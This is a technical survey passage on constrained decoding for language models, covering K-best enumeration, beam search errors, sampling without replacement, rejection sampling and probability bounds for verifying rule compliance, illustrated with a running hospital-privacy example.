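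Lin and colleagues conclude that no autoregressive model of reasonable size and speed gives positive probability to all of these texts and no others, however much data and computation go into training it. They assume a conjecture somewhat stronger than P ≠ NP, which also rules out efficient solutions that use a moderate amount of precomputed information. For a related distribution, no such model can even estimate all the nonzero next-token probabilities to within a constant factor. Kim and colleagues later adapted the argument to show that an efficient autoregressive model cannot always reproduce another model's exact conditional distribution.

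A model that writes hidden text, such as an analysis of the problem, before its visible reply can represent distributions that a plain autoregressive model can't. But the probability of a visible reply is then a sum over all the hidden texts that could have led to it, so computing this probability may be intractable even for one finished reply.

### What the theorems leave open

Pachet and Roy's results are about the worst case. If P ≠ NP, no single efficient algorithm works for every model whose next-token probabilities are quick to compute. The proof treats the model as part of the input and uses models built to encode logic puzzles, so it doesn't show that the search is hard for a particular trained model with a particular rule. Stahlberg and Byrne's work on translation models shows that exact search sometimes succeeds.

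Hard cases are not always rare or contrived. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) considers documents that give the product of two large random primes and then the primes themselves. A program can easily produce these by choosing the primes first, but an autoregressive model must write the product first and then factor it. If factoring such products is hard on average, the output distribution of any efficient autoregressive model is at a distance of at least 0.99 from the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. A required ending can create the same problem. Writing two numbers followed by their product is easy, but if the text must end in a given product, the model has to factor it to find the numbers.

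The theorems also concern exact answers, and approximation may be easy or hard depending on what counts as close. In Pachet and Roy's construction, every output has at least half the probability of the best one, so any random sample is within a factor of two of the optimum. Sampling can also estimate the allowed mass to within a fixed margin. With 10,000 samples, the share that complies is usually within 0.01 of the true value. That is too coarse to distinguish an allowed mass of zero from one of 2^−50. An estimate guaranteed to be within a fixed factor of the true value would have to distinguish them, and so would solve SAT.

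Finding any allowed output is often much easier than finding the best one, but not always. In the fixed-length version of the construction, only satisfying assignments have positive probability, so finding any of them solves SAT. A softmax gives every token a positive probability, so any m bits followed by the end-of-sequence token would satisfy the constraint, although the model might assign that output an extremely low probability.

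The rule alone can also make an allowed string hard to find. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) considers a model that can produce every string of 0s and 1s. Each position has a weight, and the weights of the positions that hold a 1 must add up to a given total. Checking a finished string only requires adding up those weights, but finding an allowed string is NP-hard. If the decoder had a perfect test for whether a prefix can be completed into an allowed string, it could write a text of D tokens with at most D × V tests, where V is the vocabulary size. Since finding an allowed string is NP-hard, the test must also be hard to compute for this rule.

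Exact search is also feasible when the best allowed output is reasonably probable. Extending a prefix never raises its probability, so a search that always extends the most probable prefix never needs to extend one less probable than the best allowed output. If that output has probability p, at most 1/p prefixes of any length are at least as probable, because the probabilities of prefixes of the same length add to at most 1. In the hospital example, p is 0.28, so the search extends at most three prefixes of each length. The bound is about 38,000 for a 100-token output whose tokens each have probability 0.9, and nearly 10^23 for 500 such tokens.

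## Generating the K best complete outputs

The methods so far build the rule into the search, which becomes impractical when the rule has no small state. A system can instead list the K most probable complete outputs under the model alone, then check each one against the rule. Because the checker works on finished text, it can be any program or classifier. In the hospital example, the most probable reply, NFD, is forbidden, and the second, AFD, is allowed, so a list of two is long enough to include the best allowed reply. Exact lists are easy to compute for models with a small state but generally not for large language models, where the usual lists are approximate.

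### Keeping K prefixes per state

K-best dynamic programming changes one step of the ordinary algorithm. When several prefixes reach the same state, it keeps the K most probable, in order, instead of only the most probable one. The table shows the hospital example with K = 2 and the latest token as the state.

| After step | State | Prefixes kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N | N (0.6) |
| 1 | A | A (0.4) |
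| 2 | F | NF (0.6), AF (0.4) |
| 3 | D | NFD (0.42), AFD (0.28) |
| 3 | G | NFG (0.18), AFG (0.12) |

The list now includes AFD, which the algorithm lost earlier when it kept only one prefix per state.

The state still doesn't record whether the patient's name has appeared, but monotonicity holds here because the score is the model's probability alone and the latest token determines all later probabilities. The list is then provably correct. If a prefix shares its state with K others that are at least as probable, adding the same ending to all of them produces K outputs at least as probable as the output that begins with the first prefix. The program can therefore drop the first prefix.

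*Better k-best Parsing* (Huang and Chiang, 2005) describes the use of a K-best list as a two-phase process. The first phase produces a list of candidates using a score that dynamic programming can handle. The second applies the criterion that matters, which may depend on distant parts of the output, and can only choose from this list.

### From the naive method to lazy enumeration

Huang and Chiang worked on parsing, the analysis of a sentence's grammatical structure. A parser often builds a phrase from two smaller phrases, so it has to combine two ranked lists. Huang and Chiang developed four increasingly efficient algorithms, all of which assume monotonicity.

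The naive method, Algorithm 0, forms every combination, sorts them and keeps the best K. Two lists of 1,000 entries give a million combinations. Algorithm 1 computes fewer because both lists are already sorted. Suppose one part has analyses with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the other has 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and a combination's probability is their product. The best combination is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. The second best replaces one of these entries with the next one in its list, giving either 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 or 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. The algorithm takes 0.24, adds that combination's two neighbours, 0.12 and 0.06, to the candidates, and then takes 0.15. It has found the top three after computing five products instead of nine. For two lists of 1,000, it computes at most about 2,000 products.

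Algorithm 1 still produces K entries for every way of reaching a state and then discards most of them. Algorithm 2 puts the candidates from every way of reaching a state into one queue, so it produces only K entries per state. Most states contribute little or nothing to the final list, however, so Algorithm 3 first runs ordinary dynamic programming to find the single best solution, then works back from the end and computes further entries only as they are needed.

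In the hospital example, Algorithm 3 first finds NFD. The second-best reply is either the best one that ends in G, which is NFG with 0.18, or the second-best one that ends in D. To compute the latter, the program goes back to F, retrieves the second-best prefix there, AF, and obtains AFD with 0.28. It never computes the second-best reply that ends in G.

In the table, E is the number of ways to build one state from others, V is the number of states, a is the largest number of parts that one step combines, and L is the number of steps in the longest solution on the list.

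| Method | What it computes | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dynamic programming | The best solution only | O(E) |
| Algorithm 0 | Every combination | O(E K^a log K) |
| Algorithm 1 | Only combinations that could come next | O(E K log K) |
| Algorithm 2 | K entries per state | O(E + V K log K) |
| Algorithm 3 | Only entries that the final list needs | O(E + L K log K) |

In Algorithms 2 and 3, K no longer multiplies E, which is usually by far the largest quantity. The measurements agree with this analysis. On 2,416 English sentences, the parsing time of Algorithm 3 was nearly constant for K up to 10,000. When used to translate 331 Chinese sentences into English, Algorithm 3 ran about 300 times faster than Algorithm 2 on average, not counting the first pass, and could produce lists of a million translations in a reasonable time.

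Efficient algorithms also improve the lists, because they reduce the need to discard partial solutions early. Huang and Chiang compared their lists with those of an earlier parser that did not merge states and relied on heavy pruning. Picking the most accurate analysis from each list of up to 100 gave a score of 96.4% for their lists and 94.9% for the earlier ones. For sentences of more than about 40 words, the earlier parser found fewer analyses as the sentences got longer, although longer sentences have more possible analyses. Huang and Chiang suspect that this parser discarded good candidates too soon because it kept at most 100 partial analyses per cell of the parsing table.

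### Listing a language model's outputs in order

A large language model has no small state, so there are no prefixes to merge. An exact list is still possible, because extending a prefix can never raise its probability. Best-first search uses this fact:

1. Put the empty prefix in a queue, with probability 1.
2. Remove the most probable entry from the queue.
3. If the entry is a complete output, add it to the list. Otherwise, extend it by every token and put the results in the queue.
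4. Repeat until the list has K outputs.

When the search removes a complete output from the queue, nothing left in the queue is more probable, and neither is any extension of what is left. The search therefore produces outputs in descending order of probability. In the hospital example, it removes N (0.6), NF (0.6) and then NFD (0.42), which is the first output. It then removes A (0.4), AF (0.4) and AFD (0.28), which is the second output. *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection* (Forster, Meister and Cotterell, 2021) identifies this procedure with Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm, which returns the best output the first time it reaches an end-of-sequence token.

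The earlier limit of 1/p prefixes of each length still applies, but p is now the probability of the K-th best output. *Best-First Beam Search* (2020) gives |V|^n as the worst case for finding even the single best output, where |V| is the vocabulary size and n is the maximum length.

The queue can also use a lot of memory. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, avoid this with depth-first search, which follows one prefix to its end before it tries the next. The search takes the probability of an output found by beam search as its initial threshold and abandons any prefix whose probability falls below it. Whenever the search finds a better complete output, it raises the threshold to that output's probability. To list K outputs instead of one, the search would use the probability of the K-th best output found so far as the threshold.

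The search can also save memory by adding each prefix's extensions to the queue one at a time. *Accelerating Speculative Decoding with Block Diffusion Draft Trees* (2026) does this for a small diffusion model that drafts text for a larger model to check. Because the draft model predicts each position independently, the program can rank the tokens at every position in advance. Each time the program removes a prefix from the queue, it adds at most two new ones. One replaces the last token with the next-ranked alternative, and the other appends the top-ranked token for the next position. This provably yields prefixes in order from most to least probable. The same approach works for an ordinary language model, but the program must run the model on each prefix before ranking the next tokens.

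All of these searches depend on the bound, which holds for the model's probability but not for every score derived from it. Many translation systems divide the log-probability by the length of the text so that longer outputs aren't at a disadvantage. Adding a very likely token can then raise the score. Stahlberg and Byrne had to keep a separate threshold for each length to make exact search work with such scores.

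### Using an exact estimate of the remaining score

Best-first search wastes effort because a prefix's probability is a poor estimate of the probability of the best complete output that begins with it. For example, the search expands a short prefix with probability 0.01 before an almost finished output with probability 0.009, even if every complete output that begins with the short prefix has a probability far below 0.009.

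In a model with a small state, dynamic programming can compute the best remaining score from every state in advance. The search then ranks each prefix by the probability of the best complete output that begins with it. This is a form of A*, a standard search algorithm that adds an estimate of the remaining score to the score so far. When the estimate is exact and there are no ties, the search extends only prefixes of outputs in the final list, so it extends at most K prefixes of each length instead of up to 1/p.

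*NovoCRF* (Qiao, Xin and Shan, 2026) applies this to peptides, which are short chains of amino acids. A mass spectrometer measures the total mass of a peptide and the masses of its fragments, and the program has to reconstruct the sequence from them. The total mass is a whole-output constraint, since no single amino acid satisfies or violates it. NovoCRF uses the running total mass as the state, in steps of about 0.002 daltons, and considers only sequences whose total is within 0.06 daltons of the measurement.

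Dynamic programming first finds the best score for reaching every state. The search then runs backwards from the permitted totals, using these scores as exact estimates of what the rest of each path can add. It lists the best 1,000 sequences, or 2,500 for peptides heavier than 1,800 daltons. It stops after 120,000 extensions, so the list can be shorter than intended, but the sequences on it are in the correct order.

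The first model doesn't account for which amino acids tend to follow one another. If the spectrum contains no evidence for part of a peptide, different orders of the same amino acids there often get the same score. Three neural networks of increasing size therefore rerank the candidates. The first network keeps 100, the second keeps 20 and the third selects the answer. They use evidence that the first model can't represent, such as fragments from the middle of the peptide. The complete system processes 203 spectra per second with a graphics processor and 67 without one. Qiao and colleagues report that it identified the most peptides on five of nine test datasets, while a transformer model did better on the other four.

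A second example comes from error correction in digital communication. In *Low-Pathwidth GRAND*, Razeghi (2026) lists possible patterns of bit errors from most to least likely and tests whether correcting each pattern gives a valid codeword. The first valid codeword is provably the most likely one, as long as the search isn't stopped early. If the noise on each bit depends directly only on the previous ν bits, the program needs at most 2^ν states per position. The result matched an exhaustive search in all 10,000 test transmissions with two short codes. The small state makes exact ordering computationally practical, but as Razeghi notes, it doesn't limit how many patterns the program must test before it finds a valid codeword.

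### What beam search misses

Beam search with width K also returns K different outputs. It takes about as much computation as drawing K samples, but it may miss some of the most probable outputs, including the best one. Suppose a reply can open in three ways, with probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. The first two openings each lead to ten equally likely endings, and the third has only one. A beam of width 2 drops the third opening at the first step, so it returns two outputs with probability 0.04 each and misses the most probable output, which has probability 0.25.

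Stahlberg and Byrne measured how often greedy decoding and beam search miss the most probable output. They used exact search to find the most probable translation of each of 2,169 sentences under an English–German model. Greedy decoding missed it for 73.6% of the sentences, and beam search with a width of 10 missed it for 57.7%. Increasing the width to 100 made beam search ten times slower and lowered its miss rate only to 53.6%.

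For 51.8% of sentences, the most probable translation was empty. Beam search rarely finds the empty translation because it compares only prefixes of the same length. For example, an empty translation with a probability of one in ten thousand is far less probable than many possible first words, so beam search discards it at the first step. Every full translation may end up with a probability below one in ten thousand, but beam search can't then return to the empty one.

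These errors were helpful. Beam search scored 30.3 on BLEU, a standard 0-to-100 measure of overlap with a human translation, while exact search scored 2.1.

How often beam search misses the best output depends on the task. Forster and colleagues found that on another translation model, a beam of width 100 missed it for 44.3% of sentences. They also tested word inflection in 90 languages, where the model must, for example, produce the genitive plural of a German noun. An inflection problem usually has one right answer, and the model assigns it most of the probability. With a transformer, the best output was never empty, greedy decoding missed it in 0.7% of cases, and a beam of width 10 always found it. Exact search was also fast, despite its exponential worst-case running time.

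### When the most probable output is a poor one

Larger models can have the same problem. In *MAP's not dead yet*, Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) ran exact search on 1,000 instructions with three 7-billion-parameter models, which are small by 2026 standards. LLaMA, which had no training in following instructions, had an empty most probable reply for 70.7% of them. This fell to 16% for Alpaca and 7.7% for Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned on complete replies. Some other replies were also degenerate. Alpaca's most probable reply to 46 of the instructions was a placeholder meaning "no output", and Guanaco's most probable reply was often a piece of the prompt.

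Yoshida and colleagues argue that even a perfectly trained model can have this defect. Suppose there are 2^100 equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and a tiny fraction of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead. Each good abstract then has a probability of about 10^−30, so at least one bad text is more probable than any good abstract unless the fraction of bad examples is below about 8 × 10^−30. Random sampling would almost never produce that bad text, but an exact K-best list would have it at the top. By the same reasoning, the problem should be worst for open-ended requests. In the experiments, most of the prompts for which LLaMA's most probable reply was not empty asked for a single fact.

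Samples from translation models show the same gap between the most probable output and a typical one. *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* (2020) reports that, with 1,000 random samples per sentence, the beam search output appeared among the samples for fewer than half of the English–German sentences outside the training domain. For sentences where any sample was an empty translation, an average of 1.2 of the 1,000 samples were empty.

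A whole-output constraint can help here. When Yoshida and colleagues required a fixed length, the most probable outputs of a translation model and a story-writing model were nearly always fluent, as long as the length allowed a complete sentence. But exact search takes much longer with a fixed length because it must explore less probable prefixes, so they limited these tests to outputs of at most 12 tokens.

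### Duplicates and near-paraphrases

A K-best list can also contain many versions of the same reply. Suppose the filler in the hospital example has ten equally likely wordings. Each version of NFD then has probability 0.042 and each version of AFD has 0.028, so the first ten entries are forbidden and the eleventh is allowed. If the filler instead contains ten independent choices between two equally likely words, it has 1,024 wordings, and the list needs 1,025 entries to include an allowed reply. In both cases, a single random sample still has a 0.58 probability of being allowed.

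*Beyond Tokens* (2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes repetitive output as a general weakness of beam search. One remedy, diverse beam search, divides the beam into groups and favours differences between them. The resulting list is more varied, but it is no longer a list of the most probable outputs.

Random sampling can return the same text several times. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers from Gemma 3 4B for each of 2,000 trivia questions. When answers were short, 30% to 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one. Beam search always returns different token sequences, and for 22.7% of the questions its ten answers together accounted for more than 84% of the model's total probability.

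Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, propose a way to list distinct outputs without a beam. The decoder first writes one output greedily and records the alternative tokens at each step that top-p or a similar setting allows. It then takes the most probable prefix ending in one of these alternatives, completes it greedily, and repeats the process. In the hospital example, the decoder writes NFD, compares A (0.4) with NFG (0.18), and completes A as AFD.

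The decoder never produces the same output twice, and it reuses its calculations for shared prefixes, but the outputs don't always come in exact order of probability. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, a small model solved 53.0% with at least one of eight outputs from this decoder. It solved 46.3% with eight random samples using the same token filter, and 32.9% with eight outputs from beam search.

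The method also looks for paraphrases. The decoder abandons a new branch if it repeats ten consecutive tokens of an earlier one after the point where they separated. In more than 85% of these cases, the finished output would have given the same final answer. This shortcut carries some risk for a whole-output constraint, because two replies with the same ending can differ in the detail the rule forbids, such as a name near the beginning.

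### Sampling without replacement

Sampling without replacement is still random but avoids duplicates. The program draws one output, removes it from the distribution, rescales the remaining probabilities and draws the next. Two ordinary samples from the hospital model are both NFD about 18% of the time. Two samples without replacement always include at least one allowed reply, because NFD is the only forbidden one.

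A program can't list every output of a language model in order to remove the ones it has drawn. UniqueRandomizer, which Shi, Bieber and Sutton (2020) introduced in *Incremental Sampling Without Replacement for Sequence Models*, solves this by storing only the prefixes it has visited, in a tree:

1. For each prefix in the tree, store the total probability of its complete outputs that the program has not drawn yet.
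2. Starting from the empty prefix, choose each token in proportion to the stored values, and add new prefixes to the tree as they come up.
3. When the output is complete, subtract its probability from its own stored value and from that of every prefix on its path.
4. Return to the empty prefix for the next sample.

Suppose the first sample is NFD. The program subtracts 0.42 along the path, which leaves 0.18 for N and 0.58 for the empty prefix. For the next sample, it chooses N with probability 0.18 / 0.58 ≈ 0.31 and A with probability 0.69. These are the exact conditional probabilities under the hospital rule, because the program has removed NFD, the only reply the rule forbids.

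UniqueRandomizer draws one output at a time, so it can stop as soon as one passes a check. For the same reason, it is hard to run in parallel. Kool, van Hoof and Welling (2019), in *Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them*, draw all K outputs in one pass. Their method relies on the Gumbel-top-k trick. For every possible output, take the log-probability φ, draw a random number U between 0 and 1, and compute

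G = φ − log(−log U)

The K outputs with the largest values of G are then exactly a sample of size K without replacement. The added noise follows the Gumbel distribution, which has a convenient property. The largest G among all outputs that begin with a given prefix also follows a Gumbel distribution, centred on the log-probability of that prefix. The program can therefore draw this maximum for a prefix directly, without listing the outputs below it. The resulting algorithm is called Stochastic Beam Search:

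1. Give the empty prefix a score of 0.
2. Extend each kept prefix by every token, and draw a value G for each extension from its log-probability.
3. Adjust the values so that the largest one under each prefix equals the score of that prefix. If Z is the largest value drawn, the adjusted score is −log(exp(−G_prefix) − exp(−Z) + exp(−G)).
4. Keep the K extensions with the highest scores, and repeat until all K outputs are complete.

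Stochastic Beam Search works like ordinary beam search, but it never discards an output that belongs in the sample. The score of each prefix equals the score of its best complete output, much like the exact estimate in NovoCRF, whereas the probability of a prefix in ordinary beam search is only an upper limit on the probability of its complete outputs. At most K prefixes of each length can lead to the K best-scoring outputs, and these prefixes have the highest scores, so a beam of K prefixes keeps them all. Apart from managing the beam, the search takes the same amount of computation as drawing K ordinary samples.

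Shi and colleagues also combine the two methods, so a program can draw outputs in parallel batches and continue with a new batch if none is suitable.

Neither method produces the K most probable outputs, since chance affects which outputs appear. The share of allowed outputs in the sample is also a biased estimate of the allowed mass. Three of the four hospital replies are allowed, so a sample of all four always gives a share of 0.75, although the allowed mass is 0.58. Both papers give weights that correct this bias. Both methods remove only exact duplicates, so a reply with one word changed counts as new.

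### Measuring near-verbatim copying

A program that adds up the probabilities of different outputs needs a list without duplicates, but the list doesn't have to be complete. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) add up probabilities this way in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* to measure how often a model reproduces its training data. They give the model 50 tokens of a training text and estimate the probability that its next 50 tokens match the original with at most five edits, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one token.

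Computing the exact probability of breaking a whole-output rule against near-verbatim copying is infeasible, because with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, more than 10^12 texts differ from the original in at most two replaced tokens. Random sampling also takes a lot of computation. If the probability is 0.001, a reliable estimate takes about 100,000 samples.

Cooper and colleagues use beam search with a width of 20:

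1. Extend each prefix in the beam by its 40 most probable tokens, with their probabilities rescaled to sum to 1, as in top-k sampling.
2. Keep the 20 most probable results, except at the last step, where all of them, up to 800, remain.
3. Select the outputs that are within five edits of the original, and add up their probabilities.

The sum is a guaranteed lower bound, because each output appears once, with its exact probability under top-k sampling, and any output that the beam missed only makes the sum smaller. Computing it takes roughly as much compute as drawing 20 samples.

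The bound is useful because memorised text is exceptionally probable. A 50-token text with a joint probability of 0.001 has an average token probability of about 0.87. It can differ from the model's most probable token at no more than nine positions, so it is likely to stay in the beam. In one test on a passage from *The Great Gatsby*, the bound was 89% of an estimate from 10,000 samples. Beam search's lack of variety is an advantage here because the goal is to find close variants of one text.

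A variant also discards any prefix that can no longer end within five edits of the original, which leaves more room in the beam for the others. It sums the probability of all the viable prefixes it drops, which gives an upper bound as well, though often a loose one.

Cooper and colleagues count a passage as extractable if its probability is at least 0.001. They tested OLMo 2 32B on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in its training data. Greedy decoding reproduced 0.61% of the passages exactly, while 1.42% were extractable word for word and 2.57% with up to five edits. The rates were close to zero on articles that appeared after the model's training.

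In total, 1,606 passages of *The Great Gatsby* were extractable from Llama 2 70B only when near-verbatim copies counted. For 1,289 of these, the model could not produce the exact original at all under top-k sampling, often because of details such as a space next to a dash. Among the 1,606 passages, the highest probability of generating a near-verbatim copy was 0.86.

A lower bound on the probability of forbidden outputs gives an upper bound on the probability of allowed ones. The method can therefore prove that a model breaks a rule against copying at least a certain share of the time. A result of zero doesn't prove that the model complies, because every copy may have dropped out of the beam.

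## Filtering the candidates and deciding when to stop

Given a K-best list, the system still has to run the checker on the candidates, choose one that passes, and decide how many to try before giving up. We assume for now that the checker never makes a mistake, so any reply that passes is allowed. Even so, the chosen reply may not be the best allowed one or an exact sample from the conditional distribution, and sometimes no candidate passes.

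### The first allowed item on an exact list

Let y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on be the model's complete outputs from most to least probable, and let y_j be the first one that passes the checker. Every other allowed output comes later in this order, so none is more probable than y_j. Therefore y_j is the best allowed output. The outputs before it are all forbidden, so the list needs this many items:

K = 1 + the number of forbidden outputs ranked above the best allowed output

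In the hospital example, only NFD ranks above AFD, so K = 2 is enough. The proof makes no assumption about the rule.

The required K also has an upper limit. If the best allowed output has probability p* and all allowed outputs have total probability Z, then the forbidden outputs have total probability 1 − Z, and each one ranked above the best allowed output has probability at least p*. At most (1 − Z)/p* forbidden outputs can therefore rank above it. In the hospital example, this is 0.42/0.28 = 1.5, so at most one can.

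Because the required K is unknown in advance, it makes sense to generate the candidates one at a time. *Lazy-k* (Hemmer, Coustaty and colleagues, 2023) does this for software that reads receipts. A model labels each piece of text as part of the total, the cash paid or the change, and the amounts must add up. In one receipt, the model's three most probable labellings of the string "56.000" break the labelling format. The fourth, which marks the string as the total, fails the arithmetic check. The fifth, with probability 4.5%, marks it as cash and passes. Beam search has to fix the number of candidates beforehand, so it does unnecessary work if the first one passes and has to start again with a wider beam if none does.

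Hemmer and colleagues measured success by multiplying a standard accuracy score by the share of documents that satisfied every constraint. Searching for a labelling that satisfied the constraints raised this score from 44.5% to as much as 82.1% on one set of receipts, and from 81.2% to 94.9% on another. They tested only documents whose correct labels satisfied the constraints. Exact listing is also unusually easy here because the model predicts each label independently.

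### When the list is approximate

Beam search can miss outputs, so the first allowed item on its list may not be the most probable allowed output. If a search missed AFD and returned only NFD and NFG, the filter would choose NFG, even though AFD is allowed and more probable. An approximate list with no allowed items is also weak evidence that no allowed output exists. If the list is exact, we at least know that any allowed output is no more probable than the last item.

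A system can sometimes prove that an approximate list contains the best allowed output. Every output that beam search missed begins with a prefix that it discarded, and no output is more probable than its prefix. So if the best allowed candidate is at least as probable as every discarded prefix, it is the best allowed output. In the hospital example, a beam of width 2 keeps NFD and AFD and discards only NFG (0.18) and AFG (0.12), so AFD (0.28) passes this test. Masked greedy decoding finds NFG (0.18) after discarding A (0.4), so NFG fails the test, and AFD is indeed more probable.

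*Certified Adaptive List Decoding for Error-Correcting Codes* (2026) uses certificates of this kind to correct errors in digital communication. A generative model samples candidate error patterns, and an algebraic test removes the invalid ones. The search stops as soon as the best valid candidate is provably the most likely one overall. Without that proof, the chosen candidate is only known to be the best in the list, and the list may not contain the most likely one overall.

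### Drawing at random until a reply passes

Rejection sampling draws complete outputs from the model and returns the first one that passes. The probability that it returns a particular allowed output y is the sum, over all possible numbers of earlier rejections, of the probability of those rejections followed by y:

p(y) + (1 − Z) × p(y) + (1 − Z)² × p(y) + … = p(y) / Z

This is the exact conditional probability. The sampler doesn't need state, a grammar or access to next-token probabilities, so users of hosted models can apply it too.

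Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* that the average number of draws needed is 1 divided by the total probability of the outputs the checker accepts. If the checker is correct, that total is the allowed mass Z, so the average is 1/Z. The probability that N independent draws all fail is then (1 − Z)^N.

| Allowed mass Z | Average number of draws | Chance that five draws all fail | Draws needed for a failure rate below 1% |
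|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 (the hospital example) | 1.72 | 1.3% | 6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 59% | 44 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 95% | 459 |

*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (2025) likewise gives a running time inversely proportional to the allowed mass. But this mass is rarely known in advance, and *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that there is no guaranteed limit on how many samples the system must reject before accepting one.

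Limiting the number of draws adds a chance that the system returns no reply, but doesn't distort the distribution of the replies it does return. The hospital assistant, limited to five draws, returns no reply 1.3% of the time, and its replies otherwise follow the exact conditional distribution.

Adaptive rejection sampling saves draws by removing each rejected output from the distribution, as in sampling without replacement, and stays exact because it removes only forbidden outputs. The saving is small when the probability is spread over thousands of forbidden outputs. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) reports cases in software testing where this method still rejected more than 99% of its draws after 1,000 samples. The paper's own exact sampler reached rejection rates of 70% to 95% after 100 samples.

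### When sampling beats the list, and when it doesn't

Suppose a model makes a forbidden claim with probability 0.9 and an allowed claim with probability 0.1, and can phrase each in 1,024 equally likely ways. Each forbidden wording then has probability of about 0.0009 and each allowed one about 0.0001, so an exact list of the K most probable outputs contains nothing allowed until K = 1,025. Random sampling takes ten draws on average to produce an allowed output, because the number of draws depends only on the total probability of the allowed wordings.

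When a model has memorised a passage, searching a list of its K most probable outputs can work better than random sampling. Suppose the model reproduces the passage word for word with probability 0.99 and otherwise writes one particular summary, and that a rule forbids the copy. The summary is second on the list, so K = 2 finds it. Random sampling needs 100 draws on average to find it, and there is a 37% chance that 100 draws all produce the copy.

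The length of the list depends on how many forbidden outputs rank above the best allowed one, while the number of random draws depends on the forbidden outputs' total probability. Sampling suits long replies, which usually have many wordings, and the list suits short answers, labels and memorised text. Sampling without replacement also does well on the latter, because it can draw each output only once, but for long replies it still has to work through many wordings of the same claim.

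### Bounding the allowed mass from part of the list

A system that knows the probability of every output it has checked can also bound the allowed mass. The allowed outputs found so far give a lower bound, and the forbidden ones give an upper bound:

total probability of the allowed outputs found ≤ Z ≤ 1 − total probability of the forbidden outputs found

The difference between the bounds is the probability of everything not yet checked. For the hospital, the bounds tighten as follows.

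| Last output checked | Verdict | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 1 |
| NFD | forbidden | 0 | 0.58 |
| AFD | allowed | 0.28 | 0.58 |
| NFG | allowed | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| AFG | allowed | 0.58 | 0.58 |

These bounds help a system decide when to stop. After two outputs, the allowed mass is at least 0.28, so the chance that five random draws all fail is at most about 19%. If the upper bound for another prompt were 0.001, the chance that 100 further draws all fail would be at least 90%, and the system could reasonably abstain at once.

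*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) uses this principle to build a verifier that developers can use to test a model before releasing it. The verifier runs the same best-first search that produces an exact K-best list, with one run of the model for each prefix it extends. It checks each output only once it is complete, and the checker can be any deterministic program. The verifier adds the probability of each allowed output to the lower bound and subtracts the probability of each forbidden output from the upper bound. The entries still in the queue account for all the remaining probability, so the bounds are correct after every step and a developer can stop at any time.

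A developer chooses a tolerance ε, and the search ends when no prefix or complete output in the queue has a probability above ε. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no other search order reaches a given tolerance with fewer runs of the model, because any method must extend every prefix whose probability exceeds ε, and this search extends only those.

But the tolerance applies to each entry separately, and many small entries can add up. In the example with 1,024 wordings, no complete output has a probability above 0.0009. With ε = 0.001, the search would end without checking any of them, and the bounds would still be 0 and 1. A hundred random samples would put the allowed mass at roughly 0.1, although only as a statistical estimate.

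The developer sets a minimum probability of compliance, such as 0.9. The verifier certifies a prompt as risky if the upper bound falls below this minimum and as safe if the lower bound reaches it. Otherwise, the prompt remains undecided. In the hospital example, checking NFD alone is enough to certify the prompt as risky. A method by Nazeri and colleagues gives only a lower bound on the probability of harmful content. As Wadhwa and colleagues note, such a one-sided bound can show that a model is unsafe but never that it is safe.

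Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models with 4 to 70 billion parameters for leaked email addresses, insecure code and toxic language. They compared BEAVER with a verifier that draws random samples and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. BEAVER certified up to 7.6 times as many prompts as risky, with fewer runs of the model. In an earlier version of the paper, BEAVER certified 25.0% of the insecure-code prompts as risky with 100 runs of the model per prompt, while the sampling verifier certified 8.8% with about 1,000, because it kept drawing the same probable outputs. For email addresses, where replies had at most 16 tokens, the two methods did about equally well.

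A model with few prompts certified as risky is not necessarily safe. In the earlier version, Llama-3.2-3B had few certified risks on most tasks, but the search nearly always used up its 100 runs before the bounds converged, so many prompts may have been left undecided. The outputs in those four safety tests were all 48 tokens or shorter. The method also needs the model's next-token probabilities, which many hosted services don't provide.

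Wadhwa and colleagues also verified prompts drawn at random from a collection of adversarial instructions. For every task and model, they concluded with 95% confidence that at least 42% of the instructions in that distribution made the model risky.

### Choosing among several survivors

When several candidates pass, the way the system chooses between them affects which goal it meets. Suppose the hospital assistant always draws five replies. If it returns the first allowed reply, or a random allowed one, it follows the exact conditional distribution and returns AFD about 48% of the time when at least one reply is allowed. If it returns the most probable allowed reply, it returns AFD whenever at least one of the five draws is AFD, which happens 1 − 0.72⁵ ≈ 81% of the time. Drawing more replies brings the most-probable policy closer to always returning the best allowed output, but further from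 the exact conditional distribution.

A system can also use a separate score, such as helpfulness, to rank the candidates that pass the filter. Ranking cannot introduce a violation, because all of these candidates are allowed, but it can only find the best reply among those the system generated.

### When no candidate passes

Methods differ in what they return when every candidate fails. The batched procedures that Mukherjee and colleagues analyse return one of the replies they drew, and *Certified Adaptive List Decoding for Error-Correcting Codes* returns the most likely candidate even though it is invalid. These defaults make sense when a wrong answer is only slightly worse than no answer. Under a strict rule, the system has to abstain instead, because these defaults would show the user a forbidden output.

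The average allowed mass isn't enough to work out how often every draw will fail. Suppose half of a service's prompts have an allowed mass of 0.9 and the other half 0.01. The average is 0.455, and a prompt with that value would fail all ten draws about 0.2% of the time. The service's actual failure rate is about 45%, because the prompts with an allowed mass of 0.01 fail all ten draws about 90% of the time.

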